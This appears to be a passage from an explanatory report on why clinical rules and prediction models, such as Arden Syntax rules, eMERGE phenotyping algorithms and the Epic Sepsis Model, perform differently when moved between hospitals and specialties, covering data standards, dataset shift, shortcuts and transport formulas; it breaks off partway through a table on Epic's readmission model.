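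Arden Syntax is a shared language for writing clinical rules. Its designers looked at existing hospital systems and gave up on a single query language because the databases and vocabularies differed too much. Instead, they wrote each rule's medical logic in the shared language and put every request for local data inside curly braces, in whatever form the hospital's own database accepted. A hospital that borrowed the rule had to rewrite the contents of the braces by hand.

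The following invented rule of this kind warns the doctor when a patient taking the heart drug digoxin has low potassium, a combination that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The comments in capitals mark the local parts.

```
data:
  new_result := EVENT {new row in CHEM where test = 'K'};      /* LOCAL */
  potassium  := READ LAST
                ({select value from CHEM where test = 'K'}     /* LOCAL */
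                WHERE it occurred within the past 24 hours);
  on_digoxin := READ EXIST
                {select * from ORDERS where drug = 'DIGOX'};   /* LOCAL */
evoke:
  new_result;
logic:
  if on_digoxin and potassium < 3.5
  then conclude true else conclude false endif;
action:
  write 'Low potassium in a patient taking digoxin.';
```

The rule starts when the laboratory files a new potassium result. It fetches the latest value from the past 24 hours, checks for a digoxin order, and writes a warning if the value is below 3.5. A second hospital could keep everything outside the braces but might have to change what is inside them, because it might have no table called CHEM and its code for potassium might be a number. In Pryor and Hripcsak's example, a request for "potas from electro" at one hospital becomes "123 from 456 to 460" at another.

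Rewriting the braces requires medical decisions as well as programming. Suppose the second hospital has two codes for potassium, one for the main laboratory and one for the bedside machine that measures blood gases. A programmer who includes only the first will miss the fastest results, which come from the sickest patients. "On digoxin" could mean that a doctor ordered the drug, that a nurse gave it, or that the patient takes it at home. All of these versions will run without an error message, but they will warn about different patients.

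Bad data can also make the same software behave differently in two hospitals. A doctor who sees a potassium of 56.6 will assume a laboratory error, since nobody could survive it, and will ignore a result that is four years old. If blood cells burst in the sample and released their potassium, the doctor will look for an earlier result. Software does these things only if someone has written them into the rule, and hospitals mark spoiled samples in different ways, if at all.

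Differences in units are more dangerous because the program may give no sign that anything is wrong. The invented rule compares potassium with a bare 3.5, which happens to be safe because the two usual units for potassium give the same number. But a blood sugar reading of 180 mg/dL, a common point for starting insulin, is 10 mmol/L in the units British hospitals use. A rule that triggers above 180 would never produce a warning there.

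Even the supposedly portable part of the rule may not suit the new hospital. The potassium threshold of 3.5 is a medical choice, and US intensive care units differ widely in the level at which they treat. Pryor and Hripcsak's format at least requires the borrowing hospital to name its own specialist to validate the rule before accepting responsibility for it. The sender must leave the space for that name blank.

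Several large software companies adopted Arden Syntax, and many hospitals ran rules written in it. But hospitals still had to rewrite the local parts, a nuisance that became known as the "curly braces problem". Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Evolution of the Arden Syntax* that any shared format for medical rules will have the same problem as long as hospitals store, request and name their data differently. They are right that the braces only made an existing problem visible. A rule in an ordinary programming language would have the same local assumptions scattered through it, where they are harder to find.

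The problem can arise within one organisation too. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues, 2012) found ten separate tools for writing decision support rules at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group with an unusually strong record in this field. Most of the rules used local dictionaries. One tool held 2,300 drug rules that worked only in the outpatient EHR. Most of them probably applied to inpatients too, but staff could reuse them elsewhere only by copying them by hand.

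### Moving patient-finding algorithms between sites

The eMERGE network, a group of US medical centres that combine health records with genetic data, has tested portability more thoroughly than almost anyone. Its researchers need to find patients with a particular disease in the records of many hospitals. One site writes an algorithm to do this, at least one other site tries it, and experts read a sample of patients' charts to check its results.

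Some of these algorithms worked very well at other sites. *ePhenotyping for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm in the Electronic Medical Records and Genomics* (Borthwick, Smelser and colleagues, 2015) describes one for finding patients with a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. It counted a patient as a case after a repair operation, a specialist visit for a rupture, or at least two specialist visits for an unruptured bulge. The PPV was 94% at the site where it was developed and 100%, 88% and 96% at three others, one of them outside the network. Most of the errors at the 88% site were patients whose artery was wider than normal but not wide enough to meet the definition.

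Unlike most clinical software, the algorithm relied on the standard diagnosis and procedure codes that US hospitals use for billing, so there was little local vocabulary to translate. But it still identified patients in different ways at different sites. At the original site, 42% of cases had a code for a repair operation, while at the site outside the network, 97% of cases qualified only through repeated specialist visits. A researcher comparing the two groups might mistake a difference in the records for a difference in the disease.

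At first, each site had to turn a written description of the algorithm into its own code, which was slow and left room for misreading. Borthwick and colleagues then built a version that sites could run directly. It kept the logic the same everywhere and left each site to load its own data. Arden Syntax had separated logic from local data in essentially the same way 20 years earlier.

Doctors' notes were harder to handle than billing codes. In *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing*, Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023) added text-reading software to six existing algorithms and moved them between nine eMERGE sites in 2019 and 2020. The additions mostly helped. For lupus, the share of true cases that the algorithm found rose from 79% to 91%, while the share of flagged patients who actually had lupus (the PPV) fell from 99% to 96%.

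The gains did not always carry over to the second site. The new version of an algorithm for patients with both asthma and chronic lung disease found 54% of cases, up from 38%, but did worse at the second site. For an inherited form of high cholesterol, positive predictive value (PPV) fell from 96–98% to 74–96%. Pacheco and colleagues write that results held steady or improved for all but the lupus algorithm, which seems inconsistent with that drop.

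Many of the failures had more to do with record-keeping than with medicine. When an algorithm required "radiology notes" and the receiving site had no such category, staff had to match the local note types by hand, as they did for departments and sections within notes. Some sites' notes contained standard patient leaflets, which the software treated as information about the patient. Sites also used colons differently, some to end a statement and others to begin a list. One site had kept many of its dermatology records on paper, so the algorithm for eczema missed many patients there.

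Permissions and technical rules also caused delays. One site needed extra approval before the software could read notes, because notes contain names and other identifying details. Another spent a long time working out which parts of its software it could legally share. Some sites did not support the programming language Ruby, and one rewrote an algorithm in Python. But a new site could usually get a finished algorithm running within weeks, while development and testing took six months or more.

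The text-reading tools in this study are now old. They mistook "atrial fibrillation/flutter is no longer present" for a current heart rhythm problem, which a 2026 language model should rarely do. A newer model would probably also solve the problems with the leaflets and the colons. It still could not read paper records that nobody has scanned, or notes it has no permission to open. A program without access to a patient's dermatology notes may conclude that the patient has never had eczema.

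### What FHIR standardises

FHIR handles part of what Arden Syntax had to leave in the braces. It defines how one program requests a patient's data from another and the format of the response, so a program can request a potassium result from two hospitals in the same way and find the value in the same place. The main change in the latest edition of Arden Syntax, 3.0, is that rules can fetch data through FHIR, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *HL7 Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems Edition 3.0*.

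A common data model does a similar job for stored records. Each hospital copies its data into an agreed set of tables, so researchers can run the same query at every participating hospital. OMOP, the best-known model, also includes a standard vocabulary, and hospitals translate their local codes into it when they copy the data.

Both remove a lot of tedious work, and FHIR makes some errors easier to catch. A FHIR laboratory result has a field for the unit, so a program can convert blood sugar from mmol/L to mg/dL before it applies a threshold. But the hospital still decides what goes into each field.

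| Part of a potassium result | What FHIR fixes | What the hospital still determines |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the test | Where to put the code and the name of the code list | Which code staff chose, and whether bedside results share it |
| Value | Where to put the number and its unit | Which unit the laboratory reports, and whether anyone filled it in |
| Time | Separate places for when the sample was taken and when the result came out | Whether staff recorded the real time of the sample |
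| No result found | How to return an empty answer | Whether nobody did the test, or the program may not see it |

Standard code lists help with the first row, but only if hospitals use them the same way. LOINC, the usual list for laboratory tests, distinguishes tests by details such as sample type and method, so two laboratories can reasonably pick different codes for what a doctor would call the same test.

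Pacheco and colleagues conclude that sharing would remain difficult even if every site adopted the same vocabulary and data model, because sites would still have their own note templates and documentation habits. Zhou and colleagues similarly expected that a common model at Partners would make rules easier to write but would not end the work of matching them to local data. Medexter's *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C* describes a proposal from the company's chief executive and colleagues to use FHIR for Arden Syntax, which would minimise the changes needed at each site but not eliminate them.

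FHIR cannot make hospitals work in the same way either. In the earlier sepsis example, it would deliver Hospital B's vital signs correctly to an old-fashioned rule or an AI agent, but they would still be four hours old. It also cannot determine what a medical term means in a given hospital. Zhou and colleagues warned that one set of rules at Partners might identify patients with diabetes from laboratory results while another looked for the diagnosis in the patient's problem list. The first set would identify a woman with an HbA1c of 7.5%, clearly in the diabetic range, but the second would miss her if her doctor had never added the diagnosis to the list. FHIR would transmit both the test result and the incomplete list correctly, and someone at the hospital would still have to decide which one the software should use.

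## How much does a prediction model's performance change between hospitals, and why?

A prediction model is trained on hospital records, so it learns local habits of testing, treatment and record-keeping as well as medical patterns. Sepsis models provide the best evidence of what happens when a model is moved between hospitals, because hundreds of US hospitals use one product, the Epic Sepsis Model, and several teams have tested it independently.

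### One model in four health systems

Epic released the first version in 2018, a fairly simple formula that gave fixed weights to items in the patient's record. Outside researchers mostly found it weak. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

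Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large referral hospital. Emory, in Georgia, contributed six academic and community hospitals. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, contributed a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site and counted the false alerts at that score.

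| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four sites. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst sites also shrank, from 0.19 to 0.10. But an alert at Oregon was still twice as likely to be right as one at Michigan. AUROC would not have predicted this difference very well, since MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but only the third-highest PPV.

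The most practical warning in the table is that the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, even though every site had fine-tuned the model on its own patients. Fine-tuning may be part of the reason, because it in effect gives each hospital its own model, and nothing in the training forces the models' scores onto the same scale. The scores are not probabilities either, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

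If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36 would no longer trigger an alert, and the hospital would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. Its staff might not notice the mistake for a long time, because getting fewer alerts, with a larger share of them correct, would feel like an improvement. If Emory copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more cases but flag many more patients who did not have sepsis, and its staff would notice within days.

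The study may overstate the model's accuracy, a problem that is hard to avoid when a model is already in use. The model's alerts may have prompted doctors to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to decide who had sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch to version 2, so the effect was probably small.

### When the blood count comes back late

Epic found in its own tests that version 2's scores are too erratic in a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has already returned a complete blood count, a routine test that includes a white blood cell count. The company advises hospitals to ignore first-hour scores calculated without it. A patient who becomes septic in that hour, before the blood count arrives, therefore never gets a usable score.

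This happened to 9.8% of septic patients at Emory, 15.4% at Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues attribute the differences to how consistently hospitals can draw and run the test in the first hour, which depends on their routines, how busy they are and their access to a laboratory. The number of patients who arrive very ill must also matter.

The researchers left these patients out of their accuracy figures, so the 60% sensitivity applies only to the rest. Among all septic patients, the alert would have caught about 42% at Michigan (60% of the 70% who were counted) and about 54% at Emory. The loss to patients may be smaller than it looks, because someone who is septic within an hour of arrival is often visibly ill, and a doctor may not need the alert. Still, a hospital might improve the tool's coverage more by speeding up its blood tests than by retraining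 the model.

### How the share of septic patients changes the PPV

As the invented sepsis model showed, PPV falls when fewer patients have the condition. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all patients who are correctly flagged, and the bottom is the share who are flagged at all. With Michigan's figures:

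PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.041) + (0.17 × 0.959)] = 0.0246 ÷ 0.1876 ≈ 13%

In other words, of 1,000 patients at Michigan, 41 have sepsis and the model flags about 25 of them, along with 163 of the 959 others. Now move the model to a hospital where only 1.8% of patients have sepsis, and keep the sensitivity and specificity the same:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.018) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.018) + (0.17 × 0.982)] = 0.0108 ÷ 0.1777 ≈ 6%

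The model would now flag about 11 patients with sepsis and 167 without it, so staff would answer nearly as many alerts for less than half the benefit.

MetroHealth did have a prevalence of 1.8%, but its PPV was 20%. The difference comes from its specificity of 96%, which cut false alerts from 167 per 1,000 patients to about 40. A hospital that knew only its own sepsis rate and Michigan's results would have wrongly expected the tool to be nearly useless.

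Much of MetroHealth's better specificity probably comes from shorter stays. The model flags a patient if any score crosses the threshold, and the median patient got 93 scores at Michigan but only 11 at MetroHealth, so Michigan patients had more chances to trigger a false alert. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, specificity was 96% at both hospitals. The model's AUROC on that measure was still lower at Michigan (0.75) than at MetroHealth (0.85).

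### Was the first version just as uneven?

Four health systems are a small sample, but the older version has been studied for longer. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction models. For version 1 of the sepsis model, it includes data from nine networked US hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. All nine hospitals were below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites. The average across all the studies was 0.65.

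Across the nine hospitals, the model tended to do worse where sepsis was more common, which may partly explain why its performance varied. At the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of patients, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. At the two with the least (4.0% and 4.8%), it was 0.72. The trend was less consistent among the hospitals in between, where one with 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70 and another with 6.5% had only 0.60. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary of the original study, adds that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients often have a fast pulse, low blood pressure and abnormal blood tests whether or not they have sepsis, so these signs are less useful for identifying which of them have it.

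Epic's deterioration index, which predicts who will need intensive care or die, had a smaller shortfall. It averaged 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own, but ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in one study. Epic's model for predicting death within a year did much worse in outside tests than in Epic's own (0.76 against 0.89), though two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients.

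Patel and colleagues stress that I², which estimates the percentage of variation between results that is real rather than due to chance, was at least 93% for every model they pooled. But chance causes very little variation between studies with tens of thousands of patients, so I² would be high even if the real differences were modest. The range from 0.54 to 0.72 is better evidence that the differences matter.

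One of their examples of a difference between sites compares two studies from the same place, the University of Michigan. At a threshold of 6, version 1 had a PPV of 12% in one study and 8% in the other, although the AUROC was almost the same (0.63 and 0.62). The studies overlapped in time, but one covered less than a year and the other more than two. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospital stays in the shorter study and 4.9% in the longer one. So even within one hospital, the PPV at a fixed threshold can depend on which patients the researchers include.

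### A model that travelled well

Duke University built its Sepsis Watch model from records of patients treated at its main hospital in 2014 and 2015, and has used it in routine care since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on records of 205,005 visits made in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, similar to or better than the 0.88 and 0.94 from tests on Duke's own patients. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the results at each threshold.

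| Emergency department | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.6 | PPV at a threshold of 0.6 | Sensitivity if PPV must be 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 84% | 20% | 76% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 82% | 19% | 71% |
| Wadsworth (no hospital attached) | 1.9% | 0.928 | 86% | 18% | 61% |
| Green (no hospital attached) | 1.0% | 0.960 | 91% | 13% | 27% |

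The model still ranked patients well after moving to another state, from an academic hospital to community ones, and from 2015 to the pandemic. A single threshold also worked tolerably at all four sites, catching 82% to 91% of cases. Summa's sites shared one copy of the model, so a score of 0.6 came from the same formula at every site, unlike scores from the separately tuned copies of Epic's model.

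But Sepsis Watch still had a low PPV where sepsis was rare. The Green department had the highest AUROC of the four and the lowest PPV. If its managers required one in five alerts to be correct, they would have to raise the threshold until the model caught only 27% of cases. Akron City's managers could set the same requirement and miss few additional cases.

These results are also weak evidence that Duke's model transfers between hospitals better than Epic's. Duke's own team led the test, all four departments belong to one health system, and the researchers used stored records, so nobody at Summa had to act on an alert. They also studied only the first 36 hours after arrival at an emergency department and defined sepsis differently from Wong and colleagues. Both choices can raise an AUROC substantially.

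### How much of the difference comes from the measuring?

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model, trained on local records, against three standard definitions of sepsis. The model ran silently on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a health system in and around Boston. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.85 with the definition that US public health officials use for surveillance, 0.89 with the one most common in research, and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's rules for hospital quality. The 0.09 spread is nearly as large as the 0.10 difference between Michigan and MetroHealth.

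The choice of patients made an even larger difference. Using the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home without being admitted, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Ranking a septic inpatient above someone with a sprained ankle raises the AUROC, but doctors don't need a model to make that distinction. A hospital with many minor emergency visits will therefore tend to report a higher AUROC than a referral hospital, even if the model is equally good at identifying sepsis among sick patients at both.

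By contrast, the type of hospital made little difference within Mass General Brigham, where the hospitals shared one EHR and one trained model. The AUROC was 0.88 in its academic hospitals, 0.90 in its community hospitals and 0.89 in its smallest rural ones. This suggests that the kind of patient often matters more than the kind of hospital, at least where the software and data are the same.

Measured performance also depends on what researchers count as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without fine-tuning on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, also near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, gave an AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the four fine-tuned sites. Checking every hour whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis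 in the next eight hours gave an average AUROC of 0.62. PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

The second method gives lower scores, partly because it compares patients at the same point in their stay. It is also closer to a nurse's task of judging whether a patient is about to get worse. Both figures are valid, but a hospital that compared its own 0.62 with another's published 0.86 would draw a false conclusion about its patients or its software.

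Version 1's measured performance also depends on alert timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two county emergency departments in Houston, using Epic's recommended threshold of 6. The alert caught 41.5% of sepsis cases when an alert at any time during the stay counted, but only 14.7% when sepsis had to follow within six hours. In half of the septic patients with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

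A hospital's alert settings also affect performance. To spare staff, many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after the first one, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the average AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, and the mute then hides a later, correct one. Hospitals with different mute settings are therefore effectively using different tools, though muting may still be worthwhile because staff can't answer 24 false alerts for each real one.

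### Three kinds of dataset shift

Even if hospitals measured everything the same way, real differences between them would remain. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Statisticians usually divide it into three kinds, according to what changes and what stays the same.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
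| Patients (covariate shift) | How common each type of patient is | The risk of sepsis for a patient with a given record | The new hospital has more elderly patients |
| Prevalence (label shift) | How common sepsis is | What septic patients look like, and what other patients look like | An outbreak doubles the number of septic patients |
| Relation between data and outcome (concept shift) | The risk of sepsis for a patient with a given record | Possibly nothing | The new hospital tests everyone for lactate, and the old one tested only worrying cases |

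Lactate builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. At a hospital where doctors order a lactate test only when they are worried, the order itself is a sign of trouble, whatever the result. At a hospital where the triage nurse orders it for everyone with a fever, the order means very little. A model trained at the first hospital would overestimate the risk for many patients at the second.

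If prevalence were the only difference between two hospitals, sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold would stay the same, and Bayes' rule would give the new PPV exactly. The calculation for a hospital with 1.8% sepsis relied on this assumption, and MetroHealth's actual PPV shows that it can be badly wrong. The assumption also failed for Sepsis Watch in Ohio. Sepsis was less than a third as common at the Green department as at Akron City, which by itself would have cut the PPV from 20% to about 6%, but the PPV fell only to 13%. Places with little sepsis tend to have healthier patients, in whom a model can rule out sepsis more easily, and this offsets some of the drop in PPV from low prevalence.

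A change in the relation between data and outcome is the most troublesome kind because a hospital can't detect it by counting its patients. It can occur even within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services at one hospital and found that 95.1% of the clinical measurements were statistically linked to sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that gap may reflect the number of patients in each service, since weak links are harder to detect in small groups. But in some services, standard warning signs such as the white blood cell count did not distinguish septic patients from others, and lactate was the only measurement linked to sepsis in all nine.

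The outcome being predicted can also differ between hospitals. Under the research definition, a patient counts as septic only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A hospital whose doctors do both readily will record more sepsis than one with the same patients whose doctors do so less readily. A model fine-tuned at the first hospital will learn to predict its doctors' habits as well as the disease.

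### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that have little to do with the disease. The classic medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which studied image-recognition networks, an earlier generation of AI, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. The networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the others'. A network could therefore score well partly by recognising the hospital, and the networks often did worse on images from a hospital they had not trained on.

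A program can appear to detect pneumonia when it only recognizes which hospital an X-ray came from. In an invented example, Hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of which show pneumonia, and Hospital B supplies 1,000, 10 of which do. The program gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one. If a researcher randomly draws one image with pneumonia and one without, there is a 57% chance that the first is from A and the second from B, in which case the program ranks them correctly. There is a 42% chance that both come from the same hospital and get the same score, which counts as half right. The AUROC across both hospitals is therefore about 0.78. Within either hospital it is 0.5, no better than chance, so the program would be useless to the radiologists in both.

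Sepsis models can use signs of a doctor's suspicion as a shortcut. By the time a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, a doctor has often already suspected it and ordered tests or antibiotics, and those orders are in the record the model uses. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much version 1 of Epic's model depended on these orders, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also removed scores from after doctors had begun to act.

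Some of that fall was inevitable, because a model has less information early in a stay. But an AUROC of 0.47 means that the model's score was essentially useless to a doctor who did not already suspect sepsis. Such a model also transfers badly, because its score depends on how quickly doctors order tests. At a hospital where doctors order them later, the score will also rise later, even though an early warning would help most there.

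Version 2 does much better on this check. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues, using the research definition, found no drop when they removed scores from after an order for antibiotics or cultures. However, removing scores from after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance did not suffer significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. Version 2 probably relies much less on the shortcut, but a hospital that uses lactate tests in an unusual way should check this for itself.

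### Predicting performance from the mix of patients

If a hospital knows how a tool performed elsewhere and how its own patients differ, it may be able to estimate the tool's local performance before installing it. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when such a calculation is valid. In its simplest form, their transport formula takes the result for each type of patient at the old hospital and weights it by how common that type is at the new one:

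new overall rate = sum over patient types of (rate for that type at the old hospital × share of that type at the new hospital)

Suppose a tool makes errors in 2% of simple patients and 10% of complex ones. At a hospital where 80% of patients are simple, the overall error rate is 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.6%. At a hospital where only 40% are simple, it is 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 10% = 6.8%. The second hospital's overall error rate is nearly double the first's, even though the tool's error rate for each type of patient is the same at both.

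We can apply this formula to the Tufts results. Among patients without sepsis, version 2 wrongly flagged 0.8% of those under 34, 8.9% of those aged 34 to 69, and 32.2% of those over 69. These groups made up about 25%, 52% and 23% of the patients without sepsis, which gives the overall false alert rate of 12.4% that Tuttle and colleagues reported. At a hospital in a retirement area, the shares might instead be 10%, 40% and 50%. The formula then predicts a false alert rate of 0.10 × 0.8% + 0.40 × 8.9% + 0.50 × 32.2%, or about 20%. The hospital's managers could expect about 60% more false alerts per 1,000 patients without sepsis than at Tufts, and they could calculate this from a published table and their own admission records.

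The calculation works for rates if the weights match the group each rate describes. The weights for a false alert rate come from the age mix of patients without sepsis, and those for sensitivity come from the age mix of patients with it. The calculation does not work for the AUROC, which also depends on comparisons between patients of different types. At Mass General Brigham, the overall AUROC of 0.89 was higher than the AUROC for any group of admitted patients, because the overall figure includes easy comparisons between admitted patients and people who went home.

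The formula also relies on the strong assumption that the tool performs equally well with the same type of patient at both hospitals, which can fail when their procedures differ. Suppose the tool achieved a 10% error rate in complex patients only because the old hospital's laboratory returned blood counts within an hour. The new hospital's laboratory takes three hours, and the error rate in complex patients there is 18%. The true overall rate is then 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 18% = 11.6%, while the formula still predicts 6.8%. Dividing patients more finely by age, illness or any other characteristic would not help, because the slower laboratory causes the additional errors.

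Pearl and Bareinboim's fuller method handles some of these cases. The user draws a diagram of what causes what, marks what differs between the hospitals, and checks whether the old results and observations from the new hospital are enough to calculate the answer. When the difference directly affects the outcome, as the slow laboratory does, reweighting the old results is not enough, and someone has to measure errors at the new hospital. The user can also mark only the differences they know about. A hospital whose patients matched Emory's exactly could still leave far more of its septic patients without a usable score if its blood counts came back as late as Michigan's.

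## Why does automation that works in one specialty fail in another?

Two specialties in the same hospital usually share an EHR, a laboratory and a pharmacy, so moving a tool between them avoids many of the problems of moving it between hospitals. But the work is different. A radiologist reads images and writes a report, while a psychiatrist may talk with a patient for an hour and order no tests. Tasks that have the same name in both specialties, such as "write the note" and "suggest a treatment", therefore differ greatly in their details.

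### Five differences between specialties

The table compares five specialties on the points that matter most for automation. The entries are generalisations, and each specialty has exceptions.

| Specialty | Main data | When an error shows | How standard the decisions are | Can staff undo the action? | Who else checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Images and a short request | Days to years later, perhaps on the next scan | Fairly standard for measurements, less so for unclear findings | Yes, until someone acts on the report | The doctor who ordered the scan |
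| Emergency medicine | Vital signs, quick tests, brief conversations | Often within hours, but patients sent home may go elsewhere | Standard for strokes and heart attacks, loose for vague complaints | Often not, as with a clot-dissolving drug | Nurses, and the ward team if the patient stays |
| Oncology | Scans, tissue samples, genetic tests, long histories | Days for a wrong dose, months for a wrong treatment | Very standard for common cancers | Rarely, for chemotherapy or radiation | Pharmacists, nurses, and a meeting of specialists |
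| Psychiatry | Conversation and behaviour | Weeks later, or never clearly | Least standard, with few laboratory tests to settle a diagnosis | Usually for a drug change, not for a missed suicide risk | Often nobody in an outpatient clinic |
| Primary care | Conversation, long records, a few tests | Months or years later | Standard for screening, loose for early symptoms | Usually, since patients come back | A pharmacist for drugs, often nobody for the rest |

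The form of the data limits what software can do. A program that reads chest X-rays can get most of the information it needs from the image file, and developers can collect hundreds of thousands of these files. In psychiatry, much of the evidence is in what patients say, how they say it and what they avoid, and only some of this is recorded.

Errors are harder to learn from when they take longer to show up. If a tool in the emergency department wrongly rules out a heart attack, a blood test may expose the mistake the same day. If a primary care tool dismisses a cough that turns out to be lung cancer, the diagnosis may come a year later from a different doctor, who has no reason to report back. A clinic could use the second tool for months and see no errors, but that would be little evidence that the tool is accurate.

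When a decision is standardized, developers can test software against a known correct answer. For example, a written chemotherapy plan lists the drugs, doses and days, so software can check an order against it line by line. But two good psychiatrists may disagree about whether to change a patient's antidepressant, and a tool that recommends what one of them would do will look wrong to the other.

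The harm a given error rate does depends on how many errors staff catch and whether the rest can be reversed. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in every 1,000 decisions. In an oncology unit, pharmacists and nurses catch 18 of them, while a doctor working alone in a clinic catches 8. Two errors reach patients in the oncology unit and 12 in the clinic, though the tool is equally accurate in both. But if the two are chemotherapy overdoses and the 12 are unnecessary blood tests, using the tool is still more dangerous in the oncology unit.

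### One kind of data, many uses

The electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, helps to separate the effect of the data's form from other differences between specialties, because the recording looks much the same whichever disease the doctor suspects. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, drew on 77 publications about AI that reads ECGs. They judged it most ready for spotting the type of heart attack that needs an immediate procedure to reopen an artery, and for screening for a weakened main pumping chamber. For these uses, prospective or randomised studies have shown faster treatment or more diagnoses. Most tools for predicting an irregular heartbeat or finding valve disease have not progressed beyond validation.

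Chen and colleagues rate ruling out heart attacks in the emergency department as a more mature use of AI than predicting future atrial fibrillation. Accuracy does not explain this ranking, since a model for the first use had an AUROC of 0.88 and a model for the second had 0.93. An emergency doctor knows what to do with a low-risk result, and further blood tests soon show whether it was right. A doctor who learns that a patient with a normal rhythm may develop atrial fibrillation has no equally clear next step, and may need long monitoring to find out whether the prediction was correct. The ranking is an informed opinion, because one author chose the studies and nobody formally graded their risk of bias, but it is still a good reason to doubt that a hospital can judge a tool's readiness from the type of data the tool uses.

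### The same model on different patients

Specialties also differ in their patients. Patel and colleagues' review of Epic's prediction models includes two that researchers tested on both broad and narrow patient groups. The readmission model predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly, and the end-of-life index predicts which will die within a year. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved each result.

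| Model | Patients | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | General inpatients, three Duke hospitals | 112,409 | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Readmission | General inpatients, Denver | 8,314 | 0.71 (0.68–0.73) |
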